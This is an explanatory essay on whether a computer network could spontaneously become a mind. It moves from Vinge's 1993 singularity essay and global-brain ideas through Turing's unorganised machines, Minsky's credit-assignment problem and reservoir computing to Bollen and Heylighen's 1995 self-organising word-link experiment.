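# Could a Computer Network Wake Up? Why Connection Alone Has Not Produced a Mind

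## Vinge's claim that a computer network might wake up

In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, suggested that large computer networks and their users might "wake up" as a superhuman intelligence. His suggestion is one of several ideas about a "global brain", a mind that humanity and its communication links would form. The popular version goes further than Vinge did, holding that a network with enough machines and connections will eventually become a mind, even if nobody sets out to build one.

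The popular form of the claim can be checked, at least partly. Since Alan Turing described randomly wired machines in 1948, people have connected large numbers of simulated neurons, living neurons, evolving programs, web pages, chess players and, in 2026, AI agents.

### The 1993 essay and its later versions

Vinge (1993) wrote *The Coming Technological Singularity* for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. He used "technological singularity" to mean the point at which technology creates greater-than-human intelligence and the old ways of predicting the future stop working. The paper lists four ways this might happen. Engineers might develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks "(and their associated users)" might wake up as a superhumanly intelligent entity. Interfaces between people and computers might become so close that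 the users would count as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

Vinge expected at least one of these routes to succeed within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He based these dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, on which the first three routes all depend. He made no separate forecast for networks, and did not specify how many machines or what connection speed it would take for one to wake up.

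Vinge's parenthetical mention of users is important. Later in the essay he discussed the Internet under "intelligence amplification", meaning technology that makes human minds more capable. He thought this an easier route than pure AI because in humans the hardest development problems are already solved. He called for using the Internet as a combined human and machine tool, and guessed that progress there might bring on the singularity before anything else did. His evidence was USENET, a worldwide system of discussion groups, whose "group mind" he credited with keeping computer systems running at all. Administrators posted their problems and other administrators answered. This was a real gain in competence, but every answer came from somebody who was already intelligent. The example therefore shows people pooling what they know, and is hard to read as an early stage of a network waking up.

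In the essay, Vinge says very little about how a network would wake up. He observed that connectivity, bandwidth, archive size and computer speed were all rising, and compared the result to the biologist Lynn Margulis's picture of the biosphere as a data processor, but a million times faster and with millions of human beings as its parts. In a separate passage he remarked that if networking spread into everyday devices, it might seem as if our artifacts as a whole had suddenly wakened. Neither passage explains what would make a faster and larger network intelligent. The number of minds is also unsettled. In a revised text, Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, networks wake as "entities" in the plural. That version omits both the USENET example and the guess that the Internet might wake up first.

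His later statements vary in strength. In *Singularity*, a message to a mailing list, Vinge (1998) renamed the route "Growing out of the Internet" and ranked several futures by likelihood. He put a very sudden takeoff from fine-grained distributed systems first and no singularity at all, because programmers never learn to manage complexity, second. A gentle transition in which humanity and its machines merge into a superorganism tied for third. He also recalled an audience member at a 1982 conference saying that this transition had happened centuries ago. In the notes for his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge asks what would follow if the Internet attained "unquestioned life and intelligence".

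Three years later he no longer required it to be unquestioned. In *Signs of the singularity*, an essay for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, Vinge (2008) described two ways a network could become effective enough to be considered a superhuman being. In the "Internet Scenario", the superhuman being is humanity together with its networks, computers and databases. In the "Digital Gaia" scenario, it is the network of tiny processors embedded in ordinary objects. In the abridged text in *The Singularity* (Zorpette and Horgan, 2008), Vinge conceded that the Internet Scenario was the most likely of his routes to leave people arguing about whether anything had happened, since there might be no explicit evidence of a superhuman player. He thought Digital Gaia would be harder to deny, because everyday reality would become so strange.

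The 2008 wording is considerably weaker. "Wake up" suggests an event inside the network, whereas whether a network is "effective enough to be considered" a superhuman being depends on observers' judgment. Vinge (2010), in notes for a talk to AI researchers, kept the original dates and still listed "Computer Networks plus Humanity" as one of the paths. He noted that the human side is limited to a few billion people however good the networks get, while the machine side has more room to grow.

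### The global brain before and after Vinge

Much of the idea is older than the Internet. In his history *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, Heylighen (2011), a systems theorist who works on the subject himself, traces one strand to Herbert Spencer, the nineteenth-century philosopher who described society as an organism. Spencer did not attribute a mind to society, arguing that consciousness is concentrated in a small part of an animal's body but spread among the members of a society.

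In 1938, H. G. Wells called for a "world brain", a permanent encyclopaedia that a large staff would keep up to date and anyone could consult. It would store knowledge for people to think with. The French palaeontologist and Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin held that consciousness grows with complexity, particularly with the number of connections between components. He therefore expected a worldwide web of thought and communication, which he called the noosphere, to end in a kind of super-consciousness. Of the writers before Vinge, he probably came closest to the popular form of the claim.

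The tradition takes its usual name from Peter Russell's *The Global Brain* (1983). *The Global Brain as an Emergent Structure from the Worldwide Computing Network* (Mayer-Kress and Barczys, 1995) summarises Russell's argument that new levels of organisation have appeared several times in evolution when a system reached about ten billion units, tightly but flexibly coupled, such as the atoms in a simple cell or the cells in the human cortex. The world's population was approaching that number. Heylighen dismisses this as a coarse analogy and points out that the usual estimate for the whole brain is nearer 100 billion neurons, which would put humanity well short of the threshold.

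Russell also had a second argument, which correcting the number does not refute. His *Towards a Global Brain*, an updated chapter of the book, compares human history with the growth of an embryo's brain, where neurons first multiply and then, once multiplication slows, send out fibres and connect. Russell argues that humanity appears to be entering the second phase, because population growth is slowing and telecommunications are spreading. The comparison leaves out that a developing brain then strengthens some connections and removes many others, depending on what the animal does and what results. Russell describes nothing in the telephone system or the web that does this.

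Heylighen criticises this strand for wishful thinking and for leaving open "precisely how and why" a new level of organisation would emerge. Evolution has produced such levels before, as when single cells gave rise to multicellular animals. But biologists regard these transitions as rare and difficult, because any cooperative whole attracts free riders, components that take the benefits and contribute nothing, and needs some way to control them. Heylighen's complaint about the lack of mechanisms carries more weight because he thinks a global brain is possible and has spent years proposing mechanisms for it.

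### Bostrom's engineered version

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up Vinge's suggestion in a section on networks and organisations in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The reading-group summary *SRG 4* reports that connected groups of people become more capable through innovations such as better communication channels, well-aligned incentives and ways of aggregating information. It lists the Internet as one human network that might become superintelligent.

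Bostrom found it incredible that machine intelligence would arise by accident, since it is hard enough to produce by deliberate engineering. In his more plausible scenario, many people improve the Internet over many years, developing better search and filtering, better formats for representing data, more capable software agents and better protocols for their interactions. These improvements might eventually form the basis for a more unified intelligence, perhaps with only one last ingredient needed.

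This story is reasonable, but the awakening it describes isn't spontaneous. Each improvement comes from an engineer who wanted something, tried a change and kept what worked. If a mind resulted, thousands of acts of design and selection would have produced it, and the network would be the place where they accumulated. If the last ingredient were a powerful learning program, the outcome would be hard to tell apart from Vinge's first route, ordinary AI, running on a great many machines. The result could still be a surprise, since no engineer need have planned or foreseen the combined effect. An article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, in which Heylighen and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel discuss a self-aware Internet, also relies on design. It suggests helping the net to wake up, for instance through a requirement, which somebody would have to write, that it monitor the gaps in its own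 knowledge and act on them.

### Three things "waking up" could mean

Arguments about the subject often go wrong because one person has intelligence in mind and another has consciousness. At least three claims need separating.

In its weakest sense, waking up means that the whole solves problems better than any person could. Researchers speak of collective intelligence when a group does better than its best member would alone. Testing for it is straightforward in principle, since one can give the group and its best member the same tasks and compare their scores. But this bar may be too low, because companies routinely build airliners, which no individual can do. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* asks whether some human organisations already have the traits that people expect of superintelligent machines, and the man in the audience in 1982 evidently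 thought that society as a whole did. To count as newly awake in this sense, a network should at least beat the same people and machines organised in familiar ways, by a wide margin and over a wide range of tasks.

Agency is a stronger claim. An agent here means a system whose behaviour is well predicted by treating it as pursuing a goal, and which would act differently if its actions had different effects. The second condition excludes rivers. A river reliably reaches the sea, as if pursuing a goal, but its water would still flow downhill if that no longer led there. One can therefore look for evidence of agency by blocking the route to the supposed goal and seeing whether the whole system finds another. Computer scientists have formalised versions of this test. A group is a collective agent if it passes the test as a whole, not merely if its members are agents that share a network.

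The third claim is that the network would be conscious, meaning that there would be something it is like to be the network. Its performance and pursuit of goals would not settle this by themselves. Neither would its testimony, since a network full of human writing will contain any sentence about inner experience one looks for. Evidence would have to come from a theory of which physical systems are conscious, and neuroscientists have been searching for a measure that would identify them. In the same issue of IEEE Spectrum, as Zorpette and Horgan reproduce it, Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi argued that consciousness does not require acting on the world, long-term memory or self-reflection. Their example was the dreamer, who is conscious while cut off from the environment.

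If they are right, a system could have almost any combination of the three properties. In a 1998 reply to critics, Vinge imagined one such combination, a superhuman system whose self-aware part was no deeper than a human being. All its extraordinary work would go on below the level of awareness, as in a person with astonishingly good intuition. He also acknowledged that people might mistake a superhuman intelligence for just another force of nature.

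This makes negative reports difficult to weigh. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in 2008 that he had asked Peter Norvig of Google whether the company had noticed any unexpected emergent properties in its network, then probably the largest anywhere. Norvig said they had not. Because Google's engineers watched their machines closely, his answer is some evidence against sudden gains in ability. It is much weaker evidence against a mind of an unfamiliar kind, because nobody had specified how the instruments would reveal one. A post on The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly's blog, says of the whole search, "we don't know what we are looking for at the moment."

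### What "emergence" does and does not explain

People who believe a network could wake up usually explain it by emergence, the appearance in a whole of behaviour that none of its parts shows alone. Philosophers distinguish a weak and a strong form. Weakly emergent behaviour is surprising, but someone who knew everything about the parts and their interactions could in principle derive it, if only by simulating them. A standard example is a traffic jam that moves backwards along a motorway while every car in it drives forwards. Strongly emergent behaviour could not be derived, even in principle, from complete knowledge of the parts. David Chalmers, who drew the distinction in roughly these terms, thinks consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence.

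Superhuman performance and agency need only weak emergence, so the concept gives no reason to think either is impossible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, raised a different objection in his 2007 essay *The Futility of Emergence*. He argued that being told intelligence emerges from neurons does not help anyone predict what brains will do. The word fits every property of everything that has parts, so it rules nothing out. He proposed deleting "emergent" from a sentence, or replacing it with "magical", to see whether anything is lost. By contrast, removing the mechanism from "The jam moves backwards because each driver brakes a moment after the car in front" would lose information that allows one to calculate how fast the jam moves.

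This objection is to "it will emerge" as an explanation. A network might still wake up for reasons nobody has yet worked out, just as traffic jams existed before anyone could explain them. But a forecast needs some reason to expect one outcome over others, and "it will emerge" fits a mind, a traffic jam and nothing of interest equally well.

### Four objections

The mechanisms known to produce competence in animals and in machine learning share certain features. A bare network lacks these features, and four objections to Vinge's idea follow from that.

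A network has no unified objective, meaning no single standard by which the behaviour of the whole is scored or selected. Disagreement among its users doesn't explain this by itself, because cells in a body also compete and departments in a firm also quarrel. Without a common standard, no change can count as better for the whole network. A change that helps people who send junk mail hurts people who filter it, and the network itself neither gains nor loses. Changes may continue indefinitely without making the network competent at anything. Heylighen's free riders add to the difficulty, since a standard that favours the whole has to hold against parts that do well by ignoring it.

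Suppose the network had an objective anyway. It would still face the problem of credit assignment: working out which parts or connections contributed to a good or bad result, so that they can be changed. Searching blindly is hopeless. A network with only a thousand connections, each either on or off, has 2^1000 possible wirings, or about 10^301. Artificial neural networks get around this by means of a training signal, feedback that tells the system how well it did and drives changes in it. If E is the error on a task and w the strength of one connection, the training program estimates ∂E/∂w, the amount by which the error would change if that connection became slightly stronger, and then applies the rule

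w ← w − η · ∂E/∂w

where η is a small step size. It does this for every connection, over and over, and each one moves a little in the direction that reduces the error. Nobody can write down the corresponding quantity for a cable between two data centres, because there is no E for the Internet as a whole. Among the people whom Zorpette and Horgan canvassed in 2008, Jeff Hawkins, who founded a company to build brain-like software, put the general point in terms of experience: intelligence depends largely on training, and not just on the size of a brain or its algorithms.

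The third objection is that a computer network may lack integrated memory, meaning stored information that the whole system can use to guide what it does next. The Internet certainly holds more text than any brain, and Russell compares links between web pages to the associations of human recall. But when a person looks something up and acts on the answer, the rest of the network carries on as before. Heylighen, who is sympathetic, says that Wikipedia comes close to the world memory Wells wanted but is still far from an active, autonomous global brain. This seems the weakest of the four objections, because a shared record can influence many people at once, and how much it does so is a question of fact.

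Finally, a system can be complex without being an agent. The atmosphere has vastly more interacting parts than the Internet and shows emergent behaviour such as hurricanes, yet nobody expects it to start pursuing goals if it grows a little larger. Presumably only a minute fraction of the ways to connect a great many parts produce a whole that pursues goals, so adding parts gives no reason to expect one. Everything Vinge listed as rising in 1993 (connectivity, bandwidth, archives and speed) is a measure of size or complexity. An intelligent network may need a lot of all four, as a brain needs a lot of neurons, but a very large network without intelligence would need them too.

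These objections concern performance and agency, so they have little bearing on consciousness if Koch and Tononi are right that a system can be conscious without acting or remembering. They are also weaker when the network includes Vinge's "associated users", who bring objectives, memories and a capacity to learn from mistakes. A network of people can therefore perform very well, but no one has yet shown that the objectives belong to the network rather than just to the people on it.

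### The brain as a counterexample

One reply is that a brain is also a mass of connected parts. No single neuron understands anything, nobody designed the wiring, and no central neuron controls the rest. If connected parts became a mind once without anybody intending it, they could presumably do so again.

Brains had no designer, but they were shaped by selection and are still trained by experience. For more than half a billion years, how well an animal's nervous system worked has partly determined whether the animal survived and how many offspring it left. Reproduction supplied a single standard for the whole animal. It also assigned credit, very crudely, because genes that tended to build worse brains tended to disappear along with their bearers. Experience then adjusts the brain more finely within one lifetime. When a reward turns out better than expected, certain neurons release dopamine,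 which helps to alter the connections that were active just beforehand. The brain is therefore good evidence that minds can arise without a designer, but not that they can arise from connection alone.

The Internet differs in that there is only one, and it has no offspring. Selection does act on its parts, on websites, programs and firms, but it favours whatever spreads or earns money, which does not necessarily make the whole more capable. Selection among parts has occasionally led to a new kind of whole, as it did with the first multicellular animals, so it might do the same with the Internet.

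Vinge came close to this answer in his 1998 replies, when he suggested watching how people built large systems. If they kept using deterministic software engineering, he would bet that complexity would defeat them and the singularity would not happen. If they began using non-deterministic, biological methods to get performance out of very powerful hardware, he thought the singularity was likely, and he expected that within ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be best described in animal terms.

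## Turing's randomly wired machines

Alan Turing had sketched a biological method half a century before Vinge's 1998 remarks on such methods. His 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, written for the National Physical Laboratory in London, describes "unorganised machines", networks of simple units with largely random wiring. The report was not published until 1968, and the people who built neural networks in the 1950s do not seem to have known about it. Copeland and Proudfoot (1996) write in *On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism* that Turing was probably the first person to consider making a computer out of randomly connected, neuron-like parts. His machines are a good first test of the popular claim because they contain little besides parts and connections.

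### Activity without a task

The simplest kind, the A-type, consists of units that are each in state 0 or 1. Each unit receives its inputs from two units chosen at random. All the units update together at each pulse of a central clock. A unit goes to 0 if both its inputs were 1 just before the pulse and to 1 otherwise, an operation called NAND. A suitable arrangement of NAND units can compute any logical function.

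Take three units, A, B and C, each of which receives the outputs of the other two. They have eight possible joint states.

| State of A, B, C | Next state | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 111 | alternates between 000 and 111 for ever |
| 111 | 000 | the same alternation |
| 110, 101 or 011 | unchanged | stays put for ever |
| 100, 010 or 001 | 111 | joins the alternation |

In state 110, for example, A and B each receive a 1 and a 0 and so remain at 1, while C receives two 1s and remains at 0.

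Any closed, finite, deterministic network must end up either at rest or in a loop. A network of N units has 2^N possible states, and each state determines the next. Within 2^N steps some state must recur, and from then on the network repeats the same sequence. For 100 units, 2^N is about 10^30, so in principle the loop could outlast any experiment.

In practice it is short. Bull, Holley and colleagues (2012), in *Toward Turing's A-type Unorganised Machines in an Unconventional Substrate*, simulated random A-type machines of various sizes and found that they typically settled after about 15 updates. In the larger ones every unit then changed state at every pulse, just as in the alternation between 000 and 111. A rough calculation explains why. If a fraction p of the units are at 1, a unit with randomly chosen inputs will find both of them at 1 with probability p², and go to 0. The fraction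 at 1 after the next pulse is therefore

p′ = 1 − p²

If half the units start at 1, the fraction at 1 then goes to 0.75, 0.44, 0.81, 0.35, 0.88, 0.23 and so on. The swings grow until, after about a dozen pulses, nearly all the units are at 0 together, then nearly all at 1. A fraction of about 0.62 would stay the same, but any small departure from it grows. Adding units doesn't prevent these swings, because averages describe a large network better than a small one. In Bull and colleagues' smaller networks, at least, some units stayed the same while others flipped.

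The looping is not very significant, because an ordinary computer is also a finite deterministic machine and would also have to stop or repeat itself if it received no input. The Internet does receive input, since people keep typing things into it. Turing's machines could take inputs too, and an input can have a lasting effect even on the three-unit network. If someone forces A to 0 while the network rests at 110, the network goes to 010, then to 111, and then blinks endlessly. That effect is a primitive sort of memory.

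Nothing in the network's wiring makes blinking better or worse than resting. An engineer who needed a warning light would want the network to start at 000, while one who needed to store a number would want the same network to start at 110.

### Why Turing wanted to educate them

Turing thought "the cortex of the infant is an unorganised machine", which suitable training could organise. The idea appealed to him on evolutionary and genetic grounds, presumably because genes would not then have to specify the brain's wiring in detail. He did not expect an A-type machine to become useful just by running for long enough. A randomly connected machine also needed what he called "appropriate interference, mimicking education".

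Turing's B-type machine had connections that a teacher could adjust. It replaced every connection in an A-type with a small device made of three more units. Two of these units together hold a constant signal, 0 or 1, until someone changes it. The third takes the NAND of this constant and the arriving signal. When the constant is 1, the device inverts the arriving signal. When it is 0, the device always outputs 1, which in effect cuts the connection, because a NAND unit with a constant 1 on one input responds only to the other. By setting these constants, a teacher could form a particular circuit within a randomly wired network without rewiring it.

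Turing asserted that a B-type machine with enough units could do any required job, given the right settings. Copeland and Proudfoot point out that this is false of the machine as he defined it. Their example is "exclusive or", which should be on when exactly one of two inputs is on. A unit with both connections enabled receives two inverted signals, so it is on whenever either source is on. With one connection disabled, it copies the other source, and with both disabled, it stays off. Switching a source on can therefore never switch a unit off, as "exclusive or" requires when the other input is already on. Copeland and Proudfoot suggest putting two devices in series on each connection, so that the inversions cancel.

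That flaw is easy to fix. More seriously, Turing had no procedure for finding the right settings. He considered this a central problem and proposed simulating the network on a computer programmed with definite "teaching policies". He would let it run for a while, then break in like an "inspector of schools" to check its progress. In 1948 the only electronic stored-program computer was a tiny pilot machine at Manchester. By the time Turing had access to a more powerful computer, he had moved on to modelling biological growth.

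Later experiments suggest that Turing was right to start with random networks. Bull and colleagues took populations of 20 random A-type networks and scored each one on logic problems. One problem had 64 cases, in each of which two input bits specified which of four other bits the network should report. The networks ran for 15 updates on each case, and the score was the number of correct answers. Each network then copied a wire, a starting state or a unit from another network, usually a high-scoring one and sometimes with an error, and kept the change if its score improved. The procedure found perfect solutions to all four problems tested. *Learning, Generalization, and Functional Entropy in Random Automata Networks* (2013) describes a related approach, in which genetic algorithms evolve both the wiring and the logical functions of random networks. Similar A-type machines had only blinked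 on and off without a score and a rule for keeping changes that raised it.

Turing came closest to such a rule in another design, the P-type, which is a modified computer and not a neural network. It starts with a largely blank table of instructions. When it reaches a blank, it chooses an entry at random and records it as tentative. The trainer can send a pleasure signal, which makes all the tentative entries permanent, or a pain signal, which erases them all. Turing managed to train a version of this machine, on paper, into a universal computer, though only after giving it an external memory. But the signals don't distinguish good guesses from bad ones, so if four of the machine's five guesses are good, a pain signal still erases all five.

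### Minsky's credit-assignment problem

In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), the AI researcher Marvin Minsky gave this difficulty its usual name, the credit-assignment problem. A chess program makes a vast number of internal decisions during a game, which ends in a win, a loss or a draw. If the program wins, it is hard to tell which decisions deserve the credit.

A B-type machine with ten units has twenty connections, each with a switch, so it has 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible settings. Suppose only one setting works and the teacher can say only "pass" or "fail" after each trial. A fail rules out one setting without showing which switches were wrong, so the teacher should expect to try about half a million settings before finding the right one. Now suppose the teacher of the same network can report how many switches are correct. Flipping any one switch raises or lowers the count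 by one, which shows the correct position of that switch, so about twenty trials are enough.

A real teacher rarely has such a count, because producing it would require already knowing the answer. Switches also interact, so one connection may be useless until three others are in place. Minsky considered dividing the credit equally, so that each of a million decisions would get a millionth of it. He thought this would work in machines whose decisions contributed more or less independently, but that such machines were correspondingly weak at solving problems. In harder cases, a small change usually makes either no difference or a very large one. He called this the "mesa phenomenon", after flat-topped hills, because a search that works by moving uphill gets no guidance on flat ground.

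Minsky's cautionary example was a program by R. M. Friedberg that tried to learn to write other programs. It generated random programs of 64 instructions, ran them, and after each success made the individual instructions more likely to appear again. It learned to solve some extremely simple problems, but took about a thousand times longer than chance would have. Friedberg's group later improved the method until it was only a little worse than chance. Minsky argued that a program works because groups of instructions act together, so rewarding instructions one at a time can mislead. A system may therefore do worse than chance even when it has an objective and a training signal.

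Minsky recommended rewarding partial successes and giving the machine a graded sequence of problems. He was not convinced that gradual, statistical learning would play a central role in intelligent machines, but he was wrong, since today's strongest AI systems learn this way. They can do so because their connections have adjustable strengths instead of on-off switches. The derivative ∂E/∂w measures how a small change in each connection's strength would affect the error, which is the information Minsky said was missing.

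### The random nets of the 1950s and 1960s

Minsky complained that many people working on "self-organizing" systems and "random neural nets" did not seem to feel the urgency of credit assignment. He had built a learning machine himself, with a colleague, in 1951. As The Scientist describes it, signals ran through a network like rats through a maze, from a random starting place to a fixed finish. When a signal took a path that led towards the finish, the machine made that firing pattern more likely in future, and the signals began to make fewer wrong turns. The builders had chosen the finish, and the machine could detect progress towards it.

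In 1954 Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark at MIT ran the first computer simulation of a small neural network, using a training procedure that adjusted the strengths of its connections. Frank Rosenblatt began work on his perceptron, a network for recognising patterns, in 1957. When he presented it the following year at Turing's old laboratory in London, he described it as capable of "spontaneous improvement", as distinct from learning under an experimenter's guidance. He credited only one earlier machine with the same ability. The cyberneticist Stafford Beer replied that this was an exaggeration, and that Albert Uttley's work in Britain had preceded Rosenblatt's. Some researchers wanted to do without reward entirely by using Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between parts that are active together. An experiment in 1995 applied this method to links between web pages.

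In the perceptron, units connected to randomly chosen points on an artificial retina each detected a simple property of the image. Further connections, with adjustable strengths, combined these properties into a decision. Minsky accepted that random connections might work well enough if a great many properties each supplied a little evidence. Even single points of the image worked surprisingly well for neatly printed characters of standard size. But he thought such a network could probably never learn to recognise, for example, figures made of two separate parts. Random wiring was extremely unlikely to produce enough relevant properties, and the perceptron could not improve the ones it got. Later networks overcame this limit because their designers found ways to train the inner connections as well.

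The biologist Stuart Kauffman studied untrained random networks as models of how genes switch one another on and off. Each unit applies its own logical function to K inputs. According to Bull and colleagues' summary, such networks settle into very simple patterns when K is 1 and enormously long, chaotic ones when K is above 2. At K = 2 they fall in between, with 5 to 15 per cent of units changing state in each full cycle of the repeating pattern. This order arises without a designer and is much more varied than the blinking of the A-type, but Kauffman's networks had no task to perform.

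### Reservoir computing

The modern descendant of these machines keeps the random network and gives up on training it. In reservoir computing, a signal enters a fixed network, the "reservoir", whose internal connections somebody has set at random and then leaves alone. A training program adjusts only the final layer, the "readout", which turns the reservoir's state into an answer. Köster and Uchida (2025), in *Reservoir Computing as a Language Model*, write the standard version as

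r_t = tanh(r_{t−1} W_res + x_t W_in)

y_t = r_t W_out

Here x_t is the input at time t, r_t lists the states of all the reservoir's units, and y_t is the output. The tables of connection strengths, W_in and W_res, are random and fixed, and tanh keeps each result between −1 and 1. Because r_t depends on r_{t−1}, and so on earlier states, the reservoir carries traces of earlier inputs. *Towards a Comprehensive Theory of Reservoir Computing* (2025) compares this to a working memory and treats the capacity of this memory as the critical measure of a reservoir's quality.

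Training takes little computation because the method avoids most of the credit-assignment problem. The output y is a weighted sum of the unit activities r_j, so if the error is E = ½(y − target)², the derivative for the weight on unit j is (y − target) × r_j. Each weight's correction can be calculated directly, without tracing effects back through the random network. This is close to the special case in which Minsky thought dividing the credit would work. The random network makes this simple method more powerful by providing many complicated mixtures of past and present inputs that the output can combine.

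Researchers still use reservoirs when they need to limit computation. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Reservoir Computing* (2026) describes the approach as a lightweight way to model time series and predict dynamical systems. Because the reservoir's internal connections don't need training, a physical medium can replace the simulated network. Brain-like hardware is one candidate, and *RECAP* (2026) notes growing interest in it. The paper also warns that simple readouts become brittle when conditions shift after training.

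Köster and Uchida tested reservoirs on language. Their models read 32 characters of Shakespeare and predicted the next one, out of 59 possibilities. The best plain reservoir reached a test loss of 2.01, which leaves about as much uncertainty as a choice among seven or eight equally likely characters. Training adjusts every layer of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. A small one reached 1.67, equivalent to a choice among about five characters, but was slower to train and run than the reservoirs. The researchers matched the models by number of trainable parameters, up to about 155,000, so the comparison is weak evidence about much larger systems.

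They also tested reservoirs with a more elaborate readout that changed its weights according to the reservoir's current state. These scored 1.73, almost as well as the transformer. None had more than 160 units, while the largest plain reservoir had 2,600. In this experiment, a better-trained readout improved the score more than a sixteenfold increase in randomly connected units did.

Reservoirs offer some encouragement to anyone who thinks connection alone could produce a mind. Nobody designs or trains the inside of a reservoir, yet it provides memory and a rich mixture of signals. That weakens the objection that a bare network has no integrated memory. Conceivably, the Internet's traffic also contains patterns that a suitable readout could put to skilled use.

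But the skill appears only when somebody adds a readout and trains it toward a target. In the Shakespeare experiment, the target was the next character, and a training program reduced the error over millions of examples. With different output weights, the same reservoir could predict something else, and with untrained ones it would predict nothing useful. (Experimenters have used the video game Pong to test whether living neurons also need feedback before their activity becomes a skill.) For a computer network to wake up in this way, something would have to act as the readout, with a standard of success and a way to learn from error. A company or a program on the network could do that, but the objective would then belong to that company or program, and the rest of the network would supply it with signals.

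## The 1995 experiment in making web links learn

People choose every link on the World Wide Web, so it isn't randomly wired as Turing's machines were. But a link doesn't change according to how useful readers find it. Bollen and Heylighen (1996), in *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks*, wrote that the web "evolves, but does not adapt". They were comparing it with neural networks, which guide behaviour towards goals and correct their own errors. Such a network acts on what it has learned, and perceiving the effects of its actions changes what it has learned. The web of the time only stored information. It grew as individual designers added pages, many of them badly organised, and no process improved the whole.

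In 1995, at the Free University of Brussels, Johan Bollen and Francis Heylighen, the systems theorist who wrote the history of the global brain, tried to add some of the missing feedback to a very small web.

### A web of 150 words

Their web had one page for each of the 150 most frequent nouns in a large collection of English texts. Each of the about 22,500 links from one word to another had a strength, whereas an ordinary web link is either present or absent. A program on the researchers' server initially set the strengths to tiny random values.

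A volunteer began at a random word and saw the ten words most strongly linked to it, in order of strength. Clicking on one of them opened that word's page, with its own list of ten. Volunteers could ask for the next ten words if none of the first ten would do, but only about a quarter did so for any given list. Volunteers therefore almost never reached links that ranked far down.

Bollen and Heylighen ran the experiment twice, for a few weeks each time, and recruited volunteers through newsgroups and mailing lists. They reported over 600 participants in each run. In *A connectionist system to restructure hypertext networks into valid user models*, they later explained that they had estimated this number from the server's count of requests. The logs suggested about ten selections per visit, and they assumed that most people came only once.

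### Hebbian learning and the three rules

The program changed the links by a form of Hebbian learning, the strengthening of connections between parts that are active together, which the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed for neurons in 1949. A common version for artificial networks is

Δw_ij = η s_i s_j

where s_i and s_j are the activities of two units, Δw_ij is the change in the strength of the connection between them, and η is a small step size. The training rule used in most of today's neural networks depends on E, the error of the whole network. Hebb's rule has no E in it, and needs only the activity at the two ends of the connection.

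In the word web, a visit to a page took the place of a neuron's activity. The program applied three rules after each click:

- Frequency added 1 to the link that the volunteer had just used.
- Transitivity added 0.5 to a direct link from the word before last to the current word.
- Symmetry, which operated only in the second run, added 0.3 to the link in the reverse direction.

Suppose a volunteer went from "dog" to "cat" and then to "mouse". Under all three rules, the strengths would change as follows.

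| Link | Rule | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| dog → cat | frequency | 1 |
| cat → mouse | frequency | 1 |
| dog → mouse | transitivity | 0.5 |
| cat → dog | symmetry | 0.3 |
| mouse → cat | symmetry | 0.3 |

Because the starting strengths were so small, this one trip could put "mouse" on the list for "dog". The next volunteer could then go straight from "dog" to "mouse" and on to "cheese", which would add 0.5 to a link from "dog" to "cheese". Some of these shortcuts made little sense. If volunteers ignored a shortcut, it gained little further strength and better links overtook it.

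Symmetry and transitivity could also link words that no volunteer had yet connected. If some people go from "mother" to "family", symmetry strengthens the link from "family" back to "mother". People who reach "family" from "father" may then see "mother" on the list, and if they choose it, transitivity strengthens a direct link from "father" to "mother".

Bollen and Heylighen described this as variation and selection, in which the transitivity and symmetry rules generated candidate links and the volunteers' clicks determined which ones lasted. At least 6 of the 20 strongest links in the second run, including the one from "knowledge" to "research", gained strength from these two rules before volunteers began using those links regularly.

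### What the links came to record

Both webs were fairly well organised after about 2,500 selections. The list for "mind" in the second run shows the change.

| Selections so far | Ten strongest links from "mind" |
|---|---|
| 0 | table, order, figure, party, question, school, act, history, fact, wife |
| 600 | thought, idea, research, problem, need, light, development, change, view, law |
| 4,200 | thought, idea, knowledge, view, education, theory, development, research, change, problem |

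These totals cover the whole web, so 600 selections meant an average of only four per word. Learning was fast partly because a single click at first outweighed all the random starting values. Later, adding 1 to a link that had already gained 50 would hardly matter. Feedback also helped, since a chosen link moved up the list, where people were more likely to choose it again.

Comparing the two runs suggests that such feedback mostly did not lock in early accidents. The runs had different volunteers and different random starting links, yet the groups of related words that formed in them overlapped by 76 per cent. Comparing individual link strengths gave a lower figure, a correlation of 0.58. Bollen and Heylighen cautioned that two runs were too few to settle the matter, and they had also added the symmetry rule between the runs.

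In the second run they found nine groups, which they labelled time, space, movement, control, cognition, intimacy, vitality, society and office. The time group included "century", "evening" and "week", and the control group included "authority", "power" and "influence". They judged almost every word to be in the right group. That seems a little generous, because the intimacy group also contained "church", "music" and "figure", and the nine published lists include only 83 of the 150 words. Still, the rules worked on one link at a time and had no information about categories, so this much order is impressive.

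The first run also had a serious fault, which Bollen and Heylighen called the attractor effect. A word that happened to have many incoming links drew more visitors. Their visits strengthened those links, and transitivity added shortcuts that brought still more people. Almost every path soon ended in one cluster of closely connected words. People rarely visited words outside the cluster except as random starting points, so the links from those words hardly improved. Symmetry reduced the problem in the second run, because every strong link into the cluster now created a weaker one leading out.

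### Where the objective came from

Bollen and Heylighen asked the volunteers to select the word most strongly associated with the one at the top of the page, without telling them what the experiment was for. When they reopened the second web to the public in 1996, the instructions on Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Adaptive Hypertext Experiment* were "Choose the most related word", with a warning against "exotic or hyper-personal relationships".

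Each click was therefore a judgement about meaning by someone who already knew English, and the program added these judgements together. If the instructions had asked for the best rhyme, the same three rules would presumably have linked words that rhymed. The rules had no error term, but the instructions gave all the volunteers a common standard, and their choices served as the training signal.

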